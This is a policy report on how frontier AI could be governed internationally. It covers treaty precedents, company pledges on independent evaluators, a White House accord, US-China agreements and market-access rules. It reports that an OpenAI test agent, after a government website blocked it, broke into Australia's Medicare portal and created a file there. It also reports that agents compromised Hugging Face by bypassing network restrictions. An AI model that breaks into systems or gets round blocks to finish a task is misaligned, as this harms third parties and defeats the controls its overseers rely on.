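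From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could not import CFCs from non-members, and they later restricted imports of products containing CFCs. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer members has given developing countries more than $4 billion to convert factories and train technicians. Companies could also sell substitutes, and the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could expect to sell them at a higher price. DuPont had resisted regulation, but it backed international limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

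Members have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But there has been some cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

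A compute cap would lack two of these advantages. Training produces no emissions that neighbours can measure, and frontier developers have no substitute product that would let them earn as much from smaller models. The trade limits and the fund would be easier to copy. For example, members could offer cheap access to approved models and chips to countries that agreed not to host forbidden training.

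### Who controlled access

In most of these cases an international body wrote the rules or named the offenders, and somebody else imposed the cost.

| Industry | Who controlled access | What a violator could lose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Member governments | Operating permission; trade, for states outside the treaty | More than 4,000 plant inspections |
| Aviation | Governments of large markets | Routes | Thailand cleared by ICAO in 28 months |
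| Shipping | Port authorities | Days in port, then entry | Detentions down from 11% to about 4% |
| Finance | Banks and their regulators | Payments and investment | More than 80 countries off the list |
| Ozone | Member governments | Imports and export markets | Almost 99% phase-out |

Restricting access to markets avoids two problems that weakened UN sanctions. A port or aviation authority can act without a Security Council vote, so nobody can veto its decision. It also acts routinely, on thousands of ships or flights, so a penalty does not have to wait for a diplomatic crisis.

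These cases are successes, and a fair sample would include more failures. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. The agreement had a similar enforcement mechanism, since other countries could collect the missing tax if a company's home country did not. The United States threatened to retaliate with taxes of its own, whereas Thailand had no comparable threat to make when it lost its air routes. After this threat, the other G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies from much of the system.

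### What AI companies have promised

No AI company yet faces an international duty like those in the table, but the leading ones have made promises. According to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same kind of access.

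The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

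On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, will publish its own assessments. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research, a British group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, though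 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Their access is narrower than an employee's. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

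Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' terms support much of the objection. Mowshowitz (2026) is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the credible partners and the useful questions they will study, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

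Apollo did win one useful protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. If an employee reveals something that Apollo cannot confirm independently, Apollo needs a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it, but can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to give one. An inspector with legal powers would not need the company's permission, and the company could not end the inspection by declining to renew a contract.

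The White House accord is also voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It is one page long and describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
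- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common auditor appointed by the government or choose a single way of testing, so each of the six companies could hire a different auditor to apply a different standard. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* quotes Trump praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and adds that the text leaves room for later laws.

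Promises like these can still have legal consequences. If a company says publicly that it tests its products safely but does not, American consumer law may treat the statement as deceptive. California is making that argument against OpenAI.

### What Australia could and could not demand

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. When a government website blocked its access to some information, the agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patient records.

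Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but waited until 10 September to email a mailbox where the public reports security flaws, according to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Officials first read the email almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

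Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI then sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where he said the company's response "was not good enough". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.

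Australia could therefore get an apology, a briefing and a public hearing. It could not punish OpenAI for reporting late, because reporting was voluntary, as both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry. Officials could search their own logs, but they had no general right to the agent's records in California. A criminal investigation could have let Australia ask American authorities for those records. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened one because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the breach broke no existing law. Hacking is a crime in Australia, but the offence usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in.

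In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that it plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make reporting of AI breaches compulsory and create a regulator that can impose "significant penalties". One recommendation is to consider a new offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Australia could enforce such a law against OpenAI's business in the country. It could also apply pressure through the approvals that new data centres need, as The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) discusses.

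On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under existing law over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He argues that the company's unsafe testing is a public nuisance and breaks the state's law on unfair competition (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says every major AI laboratory has had the same problem and that the lawsuit singles it out.

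The state is also seeking $2,500 for each violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fine would be $200,000, which OpenAI earns in about a minute and a half. The count could be much higher, but a court order to test models more securely would probably matter more than the fine. An Australian judge could make a similar order, but would struggle to enforce it in a Californian laboratory.

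An international agreement could close part of this gap with a fairly modest rule. Each member would require its developers to notify foreign victims within, say, 72 hours, the time European privacy law allows for reporting a data breach to a regulator. Members would also need to name an office to receive the reports, given how long OpenAI's email took to reach anyone senior in Canberra.

### Are the companies too powerful to bind?

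Guterres told a summit in Barbados that power is moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", dpa-AFX reported. Large technology companies have defied governments before. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring Meta to pay for news, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead. A small country that imposed strict rules on AI could similarly lose access to the best models. Governments also increasingly use those models, so a ban would hurt their work.

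But AI companies depend on things they do not control. Belfield proposes that governments let a developer accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. That would affect a company before it trained a model, which a fine cannot do. A frontier data centre also needs land, permits and as much electricity as a city. Unlike an oil tanker, which can change its flag in days, it cannot move once built.

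AI companies also need customers, and governments can restrict their access to them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide sales, or order it to withdraw the model from the European market. For a company with sales of $70 billion, the fine could reach $2.1 billion. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has suggested making access to markets conditional on the principles of the Paris Call, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by the time of the Barbados summit. A company might leave one small market, as Meta partly did, but leaving 18 markets would cost it much more.

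Home governments have the most power over companies. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public shortly before. American presidents have less freedom, because companies can challenge them in court. But a 2023 presidential order used a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry to make developers report their largest training runs, and the order stayed in force until President Trump revoked it.

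An AI company's own government can therefore usually bind it, but may not want to. Foreign governments can decide which models the company sells to their citizens, but they have much less influence over what it trains and tests at home. For example, a ban on sales in Australia would not have stopped the agent that broke into Medicare, because it was an internal agent that no Australian could buy.

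## Do the United States and China accept such a body, and what could work without one?

The United States refuses any international control of AI. China says it wants the UN to lead in making the rules, but it does not offer in its main AI policy documents to let international inspectors into Chinese data centres. The two governments have nevertheless begun to make small agreements with each other, and other countries are looking for arrangements that could work without either of them.

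### What each government has said

The United States and China set out their policies three days apart in July 2025. The White House complained in its AI Action Plan that many international efforts promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, and promised to counter Chinese influence in the organisations that write them. China treated the UN as the main channel for making rules in its Global AI Governance Action Plan.

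President Trump put the American position more bluntly at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, when he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI falls within the Council's work on peace and security because it gives more people the expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

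Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global control of AI. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He said American legislators would regulate for Americans and other governments should do the same for their own people. He also accepted international dialogue, as long as it did not turn into global governance.

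The American companies at the meeting wanted more than their government did. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify which models could. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it has no treaty or inspectors and cannot bind a member that disagrees.

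China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his speech criticising American dominance. He accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" and said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Since 2023, China has officially supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

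The September Call from Finland and Norway asks governments to explore a very similar institution, but China did not sign it at the launch. One possible reason is that two NATO members wrote it, and China may prefer initiatives that it leads. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had joined the Call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

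China has founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China had first proposed the organisation only a year earlier (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026), while the IAEA took almost three years to get from proposal to signing. But WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, which requires much less of members than opening their nuclear plants to IAEA inspectors did.

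WAICO has founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced its creation but gave no date for the agreement to take effect. WAICO could host meetings and training for its members, but the United States is very unlikely to accept a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai as a neutral inspector. Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the September Call, so the two camps overlap somewhat.

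It is hard to tell how far China's support for the UN would go. As long as the United States refuses, nobody will ask China to vote on a treaty that would put inspectors in its data centres, so China can support an institution in principle with little risk of having to accept them. An American government could test China's position by proposing such a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

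Three days after Trump rejected global control, he and President Xi Jinping ended a Washington summit with a bilateral agreement on AI. They had decided in Beijing in May to start a dialogue between their governments. In September they added a channel for AI incidents and scheduled the next talks for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. Neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of, and OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

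US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's published remarks were more general. He said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

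Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise in 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more weapons, but neither government has a practical way to check whether the other is complying. A drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that does not, and its owner could change the software in minutes.

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to slow down. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

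The agreements show that the United States does not refuse every international arrangement on AI. The Trump administration will make promises to China when it can negotiate them directly and no outside body supervises them. So far, none of these promises limits the size of the models either country may train.

### What the Bridgetown summit produced

The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. About 150 people were due to take part, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers left out military AI and did not plan to negotiate a text.

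At the summit, Secretary-General Guterres asked member states for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants governments to develop it within a year.

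A one-year timeline is realistic mainly because the framework would be voluntary. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems. Independent oversight would therefore apply only where a government adopted it, and Trump and Xi would still make that decision for the United States and China.

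The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed pools of chips that countries in a region could share. Both would be useful. Gill said that rich countries have about 500 teams to respond to cyber incidents and low-income countries have six, so many governments could not investigate an attack by an AI agent even if somebody warned them. But the Call to Action does not require anyone to pay for any of this.

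The Paris Call for AI Security, signed two weeks earlier, is voluntary too, but its companies' promises to accept independent evaluators are more specific than anything agreed in Bridgetown. (The French word *sécurité* covers both safety and security, so the Call's English name varies.)

Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue his one-year target. He will urge his successor to pay particular attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The successor can keep asking governments to negotiate but cannot make them do so. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which the United States or China can veto, so the next Secretary-General is unlikely to have plans for AI that either country finds intolerable.

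### How two rivals inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear forces without a central enforcer. They inspected each other, monitored each other by satellite, and could leave the treaties if the other side cheated.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits for 13 years. Each side also kept a team at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring, and the treaty barred both sides from hiding missiles from them. For the first few years, American officials could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of certain missile sheds within six hours to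 make the inside visible to satellites.

Either country could withdraw on six months' notice. The treaty had a joint commission for discussing complaints, but no judge to rule on them. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the inspections that might have helped settle the dispute had ended in 2001. The United States left in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many such missiles.

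New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement and status of their weapons.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits, and the United States judged that it had probably remained close to them. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In Shenzhen that November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents agreed only to hold talks on reducing nuclear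 risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

These treaties lasted 31 and 15 years, a respectable record for agreements that either side could leave. An American–Chinese treaty on AI could work similarly, with each side making a limited number of visits to the other's declared data centres and using satellites to search for undeclared ones. It would need no new agency or Security Council vote. It would cover about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so countries outside it would be less of a problem than China was for the INF Treaty.

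An agreement that treats both sides equally would be harder to reach on AI than on nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia had roughly equal arsenals, so both could accept an equal limit. American supercomputers have five times the computing power of Chinese ones. An equal cap would require the United States to give up more, while a cap that preserved the present ratio would keep China behind.

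The threat of withdrawal might also do less to stabilise an AI treaty than a missile treaty. A new missile force takes years to build and deploy, so the other side has time to respond. But a country that had quietly prepared could leave an AI treaty and finish a training run three months later. Its rival would have to keep its own chips and researchers ready to restart, and those preparations might look like cheating.

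### Clubs of suppliers

A few countries that control an essential product do not need the UN's approval to refuse to sell it to others. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has no treaty and now has 48 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export laws.

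The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made it harder to buy the equipment for a bomb, but in 2008 it exempted India from its main restriction, largely because the United States wanted to sell India reactors. A Pakistani scientist, A. Q. Khan, also got around exporters' controls for years by ordering parts from small workshops in several countries.

A looser group of countries already restricts China's access to AI chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands limited sales of the machines that make them in 2023. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the American government tried to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad. Its new rule requires licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to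 Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures.

These controls probably slow Chinese developers down. Bessent thinks China is many years behind in making its own chips. But he said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, because it is trying to replace American suppliers. Each new restriction gives it another reason to replace them, and if it succeeded, the club could no longer threaten to cut it off.

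The current controls would also need a different purpose before they could enforce an AI agreement. They deny chips to China whether or not its developers work safely, and they don't restrict unsafe American developers. Bessent has said openly that he wants American laboratories to keep their lead. A club that enforced safety would sell chips to any country that met a common standard, as Belfield proposes, and withhold them from any member that did not. The United States would have to offer China chips it now refuses to sell, and accept the same conditions for its own companies.

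If the United States stayed out, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would still control much of what goes into the best chips. They could in theory cut off American companies, but doing so would be very risky because they depend on American customers and technology, and most of them also depend on American military protection.

### Conditions for entering a market

Countries that make neither chips nor frontier models can still decide what companies sell to their citizens. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that governments should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". She also thought that a developer should pay if its AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, an American AI-risk campaign group, wants every country to exclude companies that cannot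 meet basic safety requirements. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he also calls for licences before development, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to AI that improves itself.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a coalition would need a large market at its centre, such as the European Union with about 450 million. Smaller countries could then adopt the same rules.

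Conditions of sale can cover how a product is made as well as the product itself. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects drug factories in India and China, although it has no legal authority there. A factory that refuses can lose the right to sell its drugs in the United States, so most let the inspectors in. A coalition could similarly require AI companies that want to sell in its market to let inspectors into their laboratories and examine their models, including those used only internally. That would be the closest a coalition could come to inspecting frontier developers without a treaty that binds their governments.

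The American government could forbid its companies to agree, or punish countries that asked. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought unfair to American companies. Losing chips would be particularly serious for countries that want to build their own AI. China could also refuse. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so people could download them even if the developer did no business in the country.

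The coalition might still succeed with modest rules. A company loses little by reporting incidents to foreign governments within 72 hours or letting an independent group test a model before release. It would probably rather do both than lose European customers, and several companies have already promised something similar. A company would have more reason to refuse a demand to stop training, because it might reasonably expect its next model to earn more than it would lose in European sales.

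### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would follow its instructions but refuse any that would break a designated treaty. The treaty might forbid agents to attack another member's critical infrastructure or to support a coup.

Under an ordinary agreement, monitors checking how a government uses its agents might have to see military or intelligence work that no government would show them. The proposal responds to this difficulty, since there would be less need to watch agents that could not break the treaty. The article suggests that agents could interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or under special rules with a court or arbitrators to settle disputes. The state that deployed an agent would be responsible for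 its actions, so nobody would need to treat the agent as a legal person.

The article presents this as a possibility that depends on solving technical, legal and political problems, and the technical ones are serious. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face had already bypassed network restrictions, which are much clearer than most treaties. A government could also show inspectors an obedient agent and then deploy a different one. Somebody would have to confirm which model its military computers were running, which would bring back much of the intrusive inspection that the proposal is meant to avoid.

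The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare belonged to a company. The method also restricts what an agent does after training, so it could not enforce a cap on training compute. It might be most useful as an addition to a narrow agreement, such as a promise by the United States and China not to let agents attack each other's hospitals or power grids.

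The table sets out what each arrangement might achieve if one or both powers refused to take part.

| Arrangement | One power absent | Both absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral inspection | Impossible | Impossible |
| UN risk framework | Common tests and advice for members | The same, but for few frontier developers |
| Chip supplier club | Without China, slows Chinese developers; without the United States, very little | Limits on chipmaking machines, if suppliers risk retaliation |
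| Market-access coalition | Rules for models sold to members, with more force if a large power joins | The same rules, enforced mainly by the European Union |
| Treaty-following agents | One power restrains its own agents and must trust the other | Limits on members' government agents |

### Could the refusals change?

The American refusal seems final, at least for now. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and a president who believes this will not let an international body slow American companies. His term lasts until January 2029. Even a president who wanted an AI treaty would normally need two thirds of the Senate to approve it, and the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

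But the American position has already changed once, and a later government could change it again. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Less than two years later, under a new president, it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel.

France and China refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years after it opened for signature in 1968. China denounced it as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly. Both joined in 1992, after the Cold War had ended and inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The precedent is encouraging, but joining required little of them, because as recognised nuclear powers they could keep their weapons and refuse inspections. An AI treaty that let the United States and China keep their largest models while limiting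 everyone else might attract them too, but it would not restrain the two countries that matter most.

The Soviet Union made a bigger concession when it accepted intrusive inspections in the INF Treaty under Mikhail Gorbachev, after resisting them for decades. A new leader and a weak economy probably explain more of the change than any single shock.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to agreements more quickly. Within ten months, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each could verify that ban without entering the other's territory. Even after coming close to nuclear war, they could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those out. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

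The events of 2026 look similar on a smaller scale. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel within eleven weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, but the United States still refused global control. A worse incident might well lead them to share more information or exchange test results. It would be less likely to make them accept an outside inspectorate, unless someone had already designed one that both could tolerate.

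A shock could also make the rivalry worse. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The United States and China may likewise respond by training larger models faster if a Chinese model suddenly overtakes the American ones, or if there is an AI attack that one government believes the other ordered.
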